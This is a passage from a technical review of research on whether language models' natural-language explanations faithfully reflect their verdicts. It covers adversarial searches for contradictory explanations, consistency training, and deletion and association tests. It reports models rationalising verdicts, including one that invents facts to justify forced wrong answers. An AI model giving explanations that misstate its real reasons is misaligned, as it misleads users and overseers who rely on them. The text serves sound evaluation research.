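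The explanation loss did affect the shared encoder. Camburu and colleagues used its sentence vectors for ten other language tasks and compared them with vectors from a network trained on labels alone. The joint model's vectors were significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. A control network, which had to reproduce the two sentences instead of explaining the label, was worse on six and better on two. The benefit was small, but it came from the explanations and not just from having a decoder. However, a general improvement in the encoder is little evidence that a particular explanation fits a particular verdict.

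### A template for each label

The workers' explanations fall into a few patterns. For neutral pairs they often wrote "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", for entailment "X implies Y", and for contradiction "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". Camburu and colleagues later listed 28 such templates, each specific to one label. They had not asked the workers to use any of them, and attributed them to the nature of the task and the sentence pairs.

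The standard loss encourages a decoder to learn these templates. In the training data, "Just because" often follows the word "neutral", whatever the two sentences are about, so the decoder can predict those words well from the label alone. It can then fill X and Y with phrases copied from the input. The result looks like an argument even when the parts don't fit together. For a premise about firefighters coming out of a subway station, the joint model wrongly chose contradiction and used a template that suits that label to produce a nonsensical explanation, that the firefighters could not put out "a fire station" and a fire at the same time.

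Templates also weaken the case for generating the explanation before the label. Camburu and colleagues take as evidence that the two steps can be separated the 96.83% accuracy of a network that predicts the label from a human explanation. But "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" indicates a neutral pair whatever X and Y are. The network that writes the explanation could therefore base the label on a cue word in the hypothesis and transmit it through the template, just as a selector could through punctuation.

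Filling in the template correctly is much harder. The networks that saw only the hypothesis produced about ten times as many correct labels as correct explanations. A network that can guess the label can presumably guess a suitable template too, so most of the gap must come from errors in filling it in. A correct explanation is therefore fair evidence that the decoder had information from both sentences.

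A correct label is weak evidence of a correct explanation. Camburu and colleagues ran the joint model, without further training, on MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs from many kinds of speech and writing. It chose the correct label 57.16% of the time, well above the roughly one third expected from guessing. Yet among the correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. The decoder had only seen explanations of sentences about photographs, so its failure on new subjects isn't surprising. But the label head still extracted useful information from these sentences, and the explanations did not express it.

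### Searching for two explanations that contradict each other

Unlike a mismatch, a contradiction between two explanations can be found only by running the model on two inputs and comparing the results. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) automated this search in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. They attacked the attention-based explain-first model, which had produced the most correct explanations, and did not test the joint model.

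The attack keeps the premise fixed and looks for a new hypothesis. For example, given the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicts entailment and explains, "Snowboarding is done outside." The attack first turns this explanation into statements that contradict it, by removing "not" where there is one and by moving the content from one label's template to another's. Here the entailment template "X is Y" becomes the contradiction template "X is not Y", which gives "Snowboarding is not done outside."

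To find a hypothesis that would make the model produce exactly that sentence, Camburu and colleagues trained a second network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. Given the reversed explanation, this network generated "The guy is outside." They fed this hypothesis to the original model with the same premise. The model predicted contradiction and gave the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." The attack counts as a success only if the new explanation matches one of the prepared statements word for word.

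Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the attack found 1,044 contradictions. Many repeated the same pair of explanations with a different hypothesis, so only 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. One they judged unrealistic has a kid "riding a helmet". They therefore estimate that about 443 of the 540 contradictions are genuine, a success rate of about 4.51% of the test pairs.

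The rate is low, but contradictions of this kind are hard to find by reading. The researchers read the model's first 50 explanations and found none. They then read explanations on subjects where the attack had succeeded, including 20 about women and all 16 about snowboarding, and again found none. They also tried some hypotheses that other researchers had written to confuse inference models, and the explanations stayed consistent. For example, the model wrote "A swan is a bird" for one pair and "Not all birds are a swan" when they swapped the two words.

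When a model's explanations contradict each other about the same premise, at least one is false, but it may still accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Camburu and colleagues conclude that either at least one explanation is unfaithful or the model used a faulty decision process for at least one of the inputs. They give the example of a model that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. Asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes and explains that there is a dog. Asked whether there is a husky, it answers no and explains that there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the second decision.

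In the attacked model, contradictory explanations are often more naturally attributed to a faulty decision. The second network computes the label from the explanation alone, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" did lead to the verdict of contradiction. Why the first network wrote that sentence is unknown. In a joint model, the label need not depend on the explanation, so the same contradictory explanations could come from a faulty decision or from an explanation that misstates the reasons for it.

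### A wider search, and facts added to the input

Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, extended the attack to newer models, including WT5-base, a joint T5 model with 220 million parameters. They replaced the templates, which someone has to write anew for each dataset, with three general rules. The attack adds or removes a negation, replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one. The opposites and unrelated nouns come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts.

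On WT5-base, the new search found contradictory explanations for 12.88% of the e-SNLI test pairs after trying 88,000 candidate explanations in 40 minutes, while the 2019 attack found them for 2.19% after trying 24 million over 10 days. In one case, the premise described a man on a dirt bike. The model predicted entailment for the hypothesis that he "is on a motorbike", with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. For the hypothesis that he "is riding a motorbike", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike."

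The other two models were NILE (2020), an inference model trained on about 532,000 e-SNLI examples, and CAGE, which answers the commonsense questions of CoS-E. People also judged whether each model's explanations justified its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. To reduce the contradictions, Jang and colleagues added one ConceptNet fact to the input for each thing mentioned in its fixed part.

| Model and dataset | Items with a contradiction, original model | With added facts | Human rating, original model | With added facts |
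|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| WT5-base, CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On CoS-E, people rated WT5-base's explanations above CAGE's, yet the attack found contradictions for more than twice as many of WT5-base's answers. But the CoS-E figure of 0.95% comes from only 13 contradictions, so the improvement to 0.84% is no more than one or two questions.

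Jang and colleagues report that the added facts protected 58% of the examples where the attack had previously succeeded, and that about 20% of the remaining failures were new. Taken alone, these figures would mean that contradictions fell by almost half. The 58% is presumably an average over models with very different results, because contradictions fell by only about a ninth for WT5-base on e-SNLI, and that drop was not statistically significant.

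The method works best when the model lacks a fact. With "dirt bike is a motorcycle" in the input, WT5-base predicted entailment for both hypotheses and gave the same correct explanation each time. The method works less well when the model fits an argument to its label. One premise describes a family enjoying the ocean waves at their feet. With the added facts, WT5-base predicted entailment for both "A family is at the beach" and "The family is not at the beach". Its explanation for the second verdict was that waves at their feet imply "that they are not at the beach". The fact it had received was that feet have fingerprints. The explanation looks like an entailment template with the hypothesis copied into it. A more relevant fact might have corrected the verdict without changing how the model builds its explanations.

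### Consistency as a training target

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained for consistency directly. Given a question and an explanation, they had GPT-4 write related questions and Claude 2 answer them in line with the explanation. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 on the results. To measure consistency, they had another language model, in place of a user, read an explanation and predict how LLaMA-2 would answer related questions. The score was the share of predictions that matched LLaMA-2's answers. Training raised the average score from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets they had trained on, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

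This comes closer to testing faithfulness than a search for contradictions, because it checks whether the explanation predicts what the model does on other inputs. But a model can become more consistent without its explanation changing. In one example, LLaMA-2 gave essentially the same explanation before and after training, and consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to the related questions changed. A consistent explanation can also be false. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method by starting with the explanation "all birds can fly" and constructing the consistent answer that penguins can fly. They treat consistency, plausibility and faithfulness as three separate measures, as does *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026).

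A model can also avoid contradictions and still rationalise. The invented model that relies on the word "outdoors" gave a sound argument for its verdict in all 900 pairs where the cue and the content agreed. None of those explanations mentions the word that decided the verdict, but a search limited to these pairs would find no contradictions, because true statements about the same premise cannot contradict each other. Adding facts to the input could make rationalisation harder to detect. If the facts improve the explanations for the other 100 pairs while the label still follows the cue, the model will contradict itself less often without its explanations becoming more faithful.

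## Fact-checking models that select a justification for the verdict

The inference models generated their own explanations, so nothing in the input corresponded exactly to the explanation. A fact-checking model can instead justify its verdict by selecting sentences from the text it has read. Researchers can then apply erasure, the deletion test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, directly to those sentences, and can also build it into a training loss.

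### Claims, comments and selected sentences

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses about 12,700 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. Each claim has one of six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and comes with the fact-checkers' comments, which average 39 sentences and end with a justification of about four sentences. One claim, rated "half-true", is that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The comments mention two large spills in 1970, and the justification cites them to explain the rating.

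The model reads the claim and the comments, without the justification at the end, and predicts the rating. It also scores every sentence in the comments, and the four with the highest scores become its explanation. Despite the word "generating" in the paper's title, the model only selects existing sentences. To train it, Atanasova and colleagues treated as correct the four sentences in each set of comments that shared the most word pairs with the human justification.

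*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) argues that this set-up is unrealistic, because a fact-check article exists only after somebody has verified the claim. The model therefore reads text by people who had already chosen a rating, and much of its task is to recover that rating.

Both tasks start from DistilBERT, a small pretrained network that turns text into vectors. Above it, each task has its own layers, with a "cross-stitch" connection between them. If h_E is a vector from the explanation layers and h_F one from the fact-checking layers, the connection replaces them with

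h̃_E = α_EE h_E + α_EF h_F

h̃_F = α_FE h_E + α_FF h_F

The network learns the four α values along with its other weights, and so learns how much the tasks should share. If α_EF and α_FE are zero, the tasks share nothing above DistilBERT. The larger these values are, the more each task uses the other's features. The full version has two vectors per task and another set of weights to merge them. The loss is the usual weighted sum, with 0.9 on the explanation and 0.1 on the rating, which brings the two terms to roughly the same scale.

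### Joint training compared with separate training

Atanasova and colleagues compared the joint model with two models trained separately, one for each task. They scored the ratings by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and averages over the six. They measured the explanations' overlap with the human justification by ROUGE, which counts shared words (ROUGE-1) or word pairs (ROUGE-2). Three annotators also ranked the explanations and the human justification for 40 claims from best (1) to worst (3).

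| Measure | Separate | Joint | Human justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, macro F1 | 0.313 | 0.323 | 0.443 (model that reads only this) |
| ROUGE-1 | 35.70 | 35.13 | – |
| ROUGE-2 | 13.51 | 12.90 | – |
| Mean rank, coverage of important points | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Mean rank, lack of redundancy | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
| Mean rank, overall | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |

Joint training slightly improved the ratings and slightly reduced the explanations' overlap with the human-written justifications. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the joint model had begun to choose sentences that matter for the rating, even where their wording differs from the justification. The annotators' preference for its explanations supports this idea only weakly, because their agreement on the overall ranking was 0.32 on a scale where researchers usually look for at least 0.67.

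In a second test, two annotators read an explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators were right for 30.0% of the joint model's explanations (24 of 80) and 23.7% of the separate model's (19 of 80). Even for the human justifications, the figure was only 40.3%.

This test compares the annotators' answers with PolitiFact's rating, not with the model's verdict. None of these measures shows whether the four selected sentences influenced the model's verdict. The part of the network that predicts the rating has access to all the comments, so it could rely on a sentence that the explanation leaves out.

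### Three losses for a joint model

The same four researchers took up this problem in their next joint model, described in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022). They trained it on three datasets in which people had marked the sentences that justify the correct label. In FEVER, the model predicts whether a document supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it predicts whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and in Movies, whether a long review is positive or negative.

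The network encodes the claim or question and all the sentences together. It gives each sentence a score p^E between 0 and 1, and multiplies these scores into its prediction of the label to get the final verdict, with probability p^C. This is meant to make the verdict depend on the selected sentences, but it can't guarantee that, because the vector for a selected sentence may carry information from the others. Atanasova and colleagues therefore added three auxiliary losses to the usual losses on the label and the selection.

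For the faithfulness term, the training procedure draws a random selection, in which a sentence with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of inclusion. It then runs the model again on the selected sentences alone and on the remaining sentences alone. The reward is

R_F = #(l^S = l^C) − #(l^Co = l^C) − |%(c^E) − λ|

where l^C is the original verdict, l^S the verdict on the selected sentences and l^Co the verdict on the rest. The first term counts the verdicts that survive on the selection, and the second counts those that survive without it. In the last term, %(c^E) is the share of sentences selected and λ is a target for that share. Without this penalty, the model could keep every verdict by selecting the whole text. Because the counts change in jumps, training uses REINFORCE, the same method as for the bird sentences.

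The data consistency term hides K random words of the input and compares the sentence scores before and after:

L_DC = |p^E − p^EM|

where p^EM are the scores for the altered text. The confidence indication term takes the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores, and a small linear layer uses these four numbers to estimate how confident the model is in its verdict. The loss is the error of that estimate, p̂^C:

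L_CI = |p^C − p̂^C|

Only the faithfulness term tests whether the verdict depends on the selected sentences. A model that always selected the first sentence would have no data consistency loss, whatever its verdicts were based on. Confidence indication links the explanation to the verdict only through a single number, the model's confidence in its verdict, and training can also reduce this loss by changing that confidence.

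### What the three losses changed

The first table gives the F1 score for the verdict, then the F1 score for agreement with the sentences people marked. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 89.3 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 78.3 | 87.4 / 73.8 |
| With faithfulness | 89.5 / 93.3 | 71.0 / 78.6 | 89.1 / 74.9 |
| With data consistency | 89.7 / 94.4 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 90.0 / 74.0 |
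| With confidence indication | 87.9 / 93.8 | 70.6 / 78.1 | 89.9 / 74.3 |
| With all three | 89.6 / 94.3 | 70.5 / 79.6 | 89.9 / 74.4 |

The second table shows how much each loss improved the property it targets. Each cell gives the result of training without that loss, then with it.

| Property measured | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict survives on selected sentences (higher is better) | 85.1% → 97.4% | 81.7% → 82.3% | 94.8% → 96.6% |
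| Verdict survives on the other sentences (lower is better) | 85.1% → 83.6% | 69.2% → 67.0% | 92.2% → 91.3% |
| Change in explanation scores when words are hidden | 3.68 → 2.56 | 7.83 → 3.01 | 2.34 → 1.72 |
| Gap between confidence of verdict and of explanation | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.05 |

On Movies, each loss raised the verdict score by about two points. On the other two datasets most changes were under a point, often no larger than the variation between runs. The losses did improve the properties they targeted, which Atanasova and colleagues expected and treat as a control.

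Results on FEVER show that a selection can become more faithful by this test and less like a human one. With the faithfulness loss, the model gave the same verdict from the selected sentences alone far more often, but its agreement with the human selection fell slightly. The share of claims for which it both gave the right verdict and selected a complete human explanation fell from 80.1% to 75.4%.

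The second row of the table is less encouraging. Without the faithfulness loss, the model kept its FEVER verdict just as often when given only the sentences it had left out as when given only those it had selected, and adding the loss hardly changed that. One reason may be that a document often contains several sentences that would each settle the claim. Another is that the model may not need the document. Given only the claim at test time, the model without auxiliary losses still labelled 75.7% of FEVER claims correctly, compared with 89.4% with the whole input.

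The faithfulness reward does little to discourage verdicts based on the wording of the claim. The selection covers only the evidence, so the claim presumably stays in the input. If its wording decides the verdict, the model gives the same verdict from the selected sentences as from the rest. The first two terms then cancel, and every selection of the right size earns the same reward. Atanasova and colleagues take drops in accuracy on the claim alone as a sign that the model relies more on the evidence, but training with the faithfulness loss lowered that accuracy only slightly, to 73.9%.

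One FEVER claim denies that the actress Zoey Deutch played Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Without the faithfulness loss, the model refuted the claim but selected a sentence that gives her date of birth and profession. With the loss, it selected the sentence that names the role. The verdict had a probability of 0.99 both times, so a reader could not have told from the first verdict that its justification was irrelevant.

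The three losses cannot replace human annotation. When Atanasova and colleagues trained a model without human annotations of the justifying sentences, its agreement with those annotations on FEVER fell from 93.9 to 56.1, and adding all three losses raised it only to 57.3. They conclude that a model needs human annotations to base its predictions on the correct reasons. But agreement with people measures plausibility, so a model that relied on sentences people did not mark would score badly even if it reported them faithfully.

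### Why free text is harder to test by deletion

The faithfulness reward works because the explanation is part of the input. The model takes a list of sentences as input, so it can also give a verdict on any selection of them, or on the sentences left out.

Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023), in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, used the same idea in a smoother form. If f gives the model's scores for the labels, G is the full input and G_R the selected part, their loss is

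L_F = ‖f(G) − f(G_R)‖₂

the distance between the two sets of scores. They trained the verdict model first, then froze it and trained only the networks that select words and sentences. A joint model can also lower a faithfulness loss by changing its verdicts, but here only the explanation can adapt. On PolitiFact claims, the distance was 0.27, against 0.59 for the best of four other methods that explain a finished model. Accuracy was 82.1% on the selected text and 83.1% on the full input.

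Now suppose that a model writes, "Two larger spills followed within a year." This sentence isn't in the input, so testers can't delete it from there. They would first have to decide which input sentences it draws on, and a written explanation may condense many of them or use none. Testers can give the model the explanation in place of the evidence, but that only tests whether the explanation is sufficient for the verdict. An explanation that ends "so the claim is false" would pass simply because it states the verdict, a problem known as label leakage.

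Systems that write their justifications therefore tend to use a second model to read them. In *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022), a generator receives the claim, the evidence and the predicted label, and a separate classifier rewards it for text that points to the correct label, much as in the bird experiments. *IVT-Guard* (2026), a detector of AI-generated content, has a judge read the model's reasoning with the final answer removed. The reward is positive only if the judge's verdict, the model's verdict and the correct label all agree. The penalty is heaviest when the reasoning supports the correct label but the model's answer is wrong. This scheme penalises mismatches between reasoning and verdict, including those on wrong verdicts that Liu and colleagues' explanation factor missed, but it still gives the full reward to a convincing rationalisation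 of a correct verdict.

Selecting evidence doesn't by itself prevent a model from rationalising its verdict. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards a fact-checking model for the correct label and, to guard against lucky guesses, for overlap between the evidence it selects and the evidence the dataset marks as correct. The reward doesn't test whether deleting the selected evidence would change the verdict, so it cannot show whether the verdict relied on that evidence.

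### Recent models that produce verdict and justification together

Newer fact-checkers often use one large language model to produce both the verdict and the explanation. *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaMA-2 to do this from the claim alone. It then compared the model's verdicts before and after this training and used 465 cases where they differed to find directions in the model's internal activations. Shifting the activations along these directions raised macro F1 on one set of claims from 60.59 to 64.99.

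They also had ChatGPT grade how misleading the explanations were, meaning how far they conflicted with the claim's label. The score improved from 1.90 to 1.79. If the grader used the correct label, part of this gain may come from better verdicts. Kong and colleagues call their explanations faithful, meaning consistent with their context, and set aside whether the stated reasoning is what supports the prediction.

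*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested the connection between verdict and justification in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. Devasier prompted the model to judge 500 real-world claims, with evidence supplied, and to justify each verdict. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, the model settled on its verdict within the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%.

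Devasier then wrote a wrong verdict into the output and let the model fill in the justification. According to another language model used as a judge, 44% of the justifications contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. The other 56% supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or other errors (6%). One claim gave the correct date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, 26 October 2020. Forced to refute it, the model wrote that she was confirmed on 26 September, although the evidence contained no dates. Because Devasier supplied the verdict himself, the model's stated reasons cannot have produced it. Rationalisation is rarely this easy to establish, but the 56% is a rate for forced errors, not for the model's ordinary verdicts.

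In the reverse test, he supplied these flawed justifications, hid words such as "true" and "refuted", and had the model fill in the verdict. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it had human justifications. Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the justification. But the model followed only 26.6% of the justifications for a claim, compared with 85.6% of those against one. He attributes this difference partly to the hidden words, which left supporting justifications with few clear signals, and partly to a tendency to treat a claim under scrutiny as false.

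## One text-to-text model for label and explanation, and tests of whether they are linked

Researchers can't delete a free-text explanation from the input, so they have looked for other signs that it is connected to the label. Some of the first such tests used WT5, the version of T5 that writes the label and the explanation as a single string.

### A label and an explanation in one string

Narang and colleagues kept T5's architecture and loss unchanged and requested explanations by including the word "explain" in the input. They trained two models, one with 220 million parameters and one with 11 billion, on four datasets. The explanations are free text in e-SNLI and CoS-E, while in Movies and MultiRC the models copy passages from the input.

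For each dataset, crowd workers saw 100 inputs with the larger model's label and explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label. An explanation passed if most of its five workers said yes. Other workers rated the datasets' own explanations for comparison.

| Dataset | Label score, best earlier system | Label score, WT5 (11 billion) | Human explanations that passed | WT5 explanations that passed |
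|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 92.3 | 78% | 90% |
| CoS-E | 83.7 | 82.7 | 16% | 30% |
| Movies | 92.2 | 99.0 | 99% | 94% |
| MultiRC | 87.6 | 86.6 | 51% | 50% |

(The label score is accuracy, except for MultiRC, where it is F1.)

The low figures for CoS-E are partly due to poor human explanations in the dataset. For a question about what a girl thinks boys have, the answer is "cooties" and the human explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". On e-SNLI, the model's explanations passed more often than the human ones and scored higher on BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording. Narang and colleagues doubt that the model's explanations are better, and suggest that it has learned incidental patterns in the dataset's explanations. The workers judged only whether the explanation supported the label, so a good rationalisation would also pass.

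The model learned to write free-text explanations from very few examples. Narang and colleagues kept all the labels in the training data but removed most of the explanations. With 100 explanations left, the model still had a higher BLEU score on e-SNLI than the best earlier system, which had trained on the full set of more than half a million, and its label accuracy hardly changed. On CoS-E, neither score fell. The model needed more annotated examples to learn to explain by copying passages, and on MultiRC it failed completely at this with fewer than 10,000.

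T5 could already write fluent English, so 100 examples were presumably enough to teach it what an explanation should look like, but not how to report what led to its own labels.

The ability to explain also carried over to datasets without explanations. After training on e-SNLI's explanations and MultiNLI's labels, the model explained its MultiNLI verdicts, and workers accepted 82% of the explanations. Only 1.92% of the explanations from Camburu and colleagues' joint model were correct on the same dataset, though that model was far smaller and had never trained on MultiNLI. After training on explanations from e-SNLI alone, WT5 could also explain some CoS-E answers if the researchers renamed the "question" a "premise". Asked where one can obtain a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and gave the explanation "A bass fiddle is an instrument."

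Narang and colleagues call all this a surface-level improvement in interpretability. They warn that the model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of describing how it reached its prediction.

### What a reader can recover from the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues followed up on that warning using the smaller T5. They first compared the joint model's explanations with those of a pipeline. They trained another T5 as a reader, to predict the correct label from a human explanation without the question or sentence pair. For CoS-E, the input also included the answer choices, three in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. They then gave the reader explanations from humans, the joint model, and the pipeline's first model, which had learned to write explanations without being given labels.

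| Dataset | Reader's accuracy from human explanations | From joint model's | From pipeline's | Joint model's own label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% | 90.81% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% | 64.84% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% | 55.61% |

They conclude that an explanation should depend on the label as well as the input. A model that explains first has to work out the label implicitly, without any labels in its training. This matters less on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training pairs for three labels, than on CoS-E v1.0, which has 7,610 training questions and 6,387 different answer options.

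The last column suggests another reason for the joint model's advantage. The model writes the label first, so its explanation can simply repeat the label, and the reader recovers the correct answer almost as often as the joint model gives it. Wiegreffe and colleagues print the joint model's output for four CoS-E questions, and three of the explanations do little more than repeat the label, such as "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning" and "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." The gain of 8.53 points on CoS-E v1.0 therefore shows that the joint explanations convey the label more reliably, which is label leakage, but not necessarily that they contain more of the reasons.

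The pipeline also loses accuracy because its second model never sees the question. With human explanations, a model that also read the input was more accurate than one that read only the explanation, by 5.58 points on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 points on v1.11, so free-text explanations often don't contain enough to determine the verdict. The gain on e-SNLI was only 1.05 points, probably because its workers were told to write self-contained explanations. Even so, some e-SNLI explanations are ambiguous without the sentences. For example, "A woman is not a person" could point to contradiction or entailment, depending on the pair.

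Training on explanations as well as labels made the model's verdicts on CoS-E less accurate. A T5 trained only on labels reached 69.16% on v1.0 and 61.75% on v1.11, which is 4.32 and 6.14 points above the joint model. On e-SNLI the difference was 0.14 points.

### Adding noise to the input

These comparisons treat the explanation as a message to a reader. To find out whether the label and the explanation are connected inside the joint model, Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of what they call association. Both need a measure of how good an explanation is, and they used

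quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

where each accuracy belongs to a separate T5 that predicts the correct label. Human explanations scored 21.26 on CoS-E v1.0. The joint model's scored −6.21, which means that they made the predictions worse, because an explanation of a wrong verdict argues for the wrong answer.

This measure conflicts with the advice of Jacovi and Goldberg, who say tests of faithfulness should not use correct labels, since a method should also be able to explain a model's mistakes. Here, a faithful account of a mistake lowers the quality score. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose the measure because under heavy noise the model often gives no verdict for a simulator to predict. They acknowledge that a low score can come from a bad explanation or a bad label.

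The first test is *robustness equivalence*. T5 represents each input token as a vector x_i, and the test replaces it with

x_i + ε_i, where ε_i is random noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

The noise variance σ² rises from 0 to 35 without retraining. If a level of noise ruins only the label or only the explanation, the processes that produce them cannot be strongly associated. If it ruins both or neither, the model passes at that level.

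On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most sharply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. On the hamburger question, the model answered "have fun" and gave a valid explanation up to a variance of 15, although the wording changed. At 20 it no longer gave a recognisable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The two outputs also failed at similar levels on CoS-E v1.11 and on e-SNLI, where most of the change came between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that label and explanation are highly associated on all three datasets.

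A model could pass this test without using the same reasons for both outputs. Take the invented model that labels a sentence pair by the word "outdoors" and explains the label by the content. The noise has the same variance for every token, so it will obscure "outdoors" and "climbs" at about the same noise level. Because the label and the explanation both depend on a shared encoder that receives these corrupted vectors, both will fail together even though they rely on different words.

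Joint failure is even more likely because the model writes the explanation after the label. If noise changes the label, the explanation will tend to support the new one, and the quality score falls because the new label is usually wrong. For example, on a question about where a man watching a game would want air conditioning, noise with a variance of 20 changed the answer from "house" to "movie theatre", and the model explained that a "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie".

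At high noise, the model also often fails to write the word "explanation:" that separates the label from the explanation. The researchers then count the label as wrong, so accuracy falls to zero rather than to the level of guessing. The simultaneous collapse is therefore partly a general failure to produce well-formed text.

The test does rule out some kinds of model, such as a joint model that learned a stock explanation for each question type that hardly depended on the input. Such a model's explanations could have stayed intact while its label accuracy collapsed.

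### Masking the words that matter

The second test, *feature importance agreement*, asks whether the same input words matter to both outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues measure how much input token i matters to the label by

a_i = Σ_k ‖∇_(x_i) ℓ_k‖₁

where ℓ_k is the model's score for output token k, and the sum covers the tokens of the label. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and the double bars add up the sizes of its entries. Summing over the tokens of the explanation instead gives each input token's importance to the explanation.

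They then mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in every training and test example and retrain the model on the masked data. A typical e-SNLI pair has about 20 tokens, so this removes between two and six. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the model was never trained on inputs with so many gaps. For comparison, they also mask the same number of tokens at random.

As a check on the gradients, they first confirmed that masking the words important to the label lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and likewise for the explanation. They then crossed the two. Masking the words important to the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking, though less than masking the label's own important words. Masking the words important to the label reduced the quality of the explanations more than random masking. Both results held on all three datasets. (Wu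 and Mooney had earlier used agreement of this kind as a training loss for a model that answers questions about images.)

This is better evidence than the noise test, because it distinguishes between words. If the invented model were retrained with words such as "climbs" and "tree" masked, and still relied on "outdoors", its accuracy would not fall, whereas random masking would sometimes hide "outdoors" and lower it. The model would fail the test in this direction. It could pass in the other direction, because hiding "outdoors" would lead to wrong labels and so to explanations that argue for them. Wiegreffe and colleagues require a difference from random masking in only one direction, but T5 showed it in both.

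Doing better than random masking is only weak evidence that the label and explanation are linked. Words like "a" and "the" matter little to either output, so even if the model produced the two for different reasons, they would overlap more than chance because both need the nouns and verbs. For the hamburger question, the label depended heavily on the answer choice "have fun", while the explanation depended more evenly on the whole input, with peaks at words such as "trying". Retraining adds more uncertainty because the drop in accuracy occurs in a new model, which may not rely on the same words as the original.

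The results are also averages over a dataset. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model bases its verdict on the content for 800 of 1,000 inputs and on a cue for the other 200, but always cites the content in its explanation. Masking content words would lower label accuracy, so the test would find an association between label and explanation. Yet 200 of the explanations could be rationalisations, and the results would not show which ones.

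### Whether a pass can be a matter of degree

Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that association between the label and the explanation is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the two had nothing in common, the explanation could not describe what produced the label. But they can share the encoder and most of the important words while the explanation still leaves out what determined the label.

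Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to the tests on narrower grounds. They suggest that T5 may have passed because the similarity thresholds were loose and because Wiegreffe and colleagues did not justify or vary many of their design choices. For example, the noise test does not specify how far apart the two points of failure must be for a model to fail the test. The masking test has a similar problem because its quality score can rise again when an explanation is so bad that the predicting model ignores it. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore had to interpret the curves differently before and after their lowest points.

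Wiegreffe and colleagues reply that faithfulness comes in degrees, a view they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. They describe their tests as a step towards placing joint models on a spectrum. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) supports the premise, arguing that nobody can establish complete faithfulness without reverse-engineering several billion parameters.

The premise is reasonable, but it supports the tests only if a better result means a more faithful model. Failing a necessary condition can show that a model is low on the spectrum, but passing doesn't show where the model falls. Wiegreffe and colleagues also did not run the tests on a model known to rationalise, which would have shown how badly such a model does. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes a similar check. It uses models edited so that one of two explanations is known to be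 the faithful one, and counts how often a test scores that explanation higher.

The association tests also give only one result per dataset, so they are little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular explanation.

### Comparing the computations more closely

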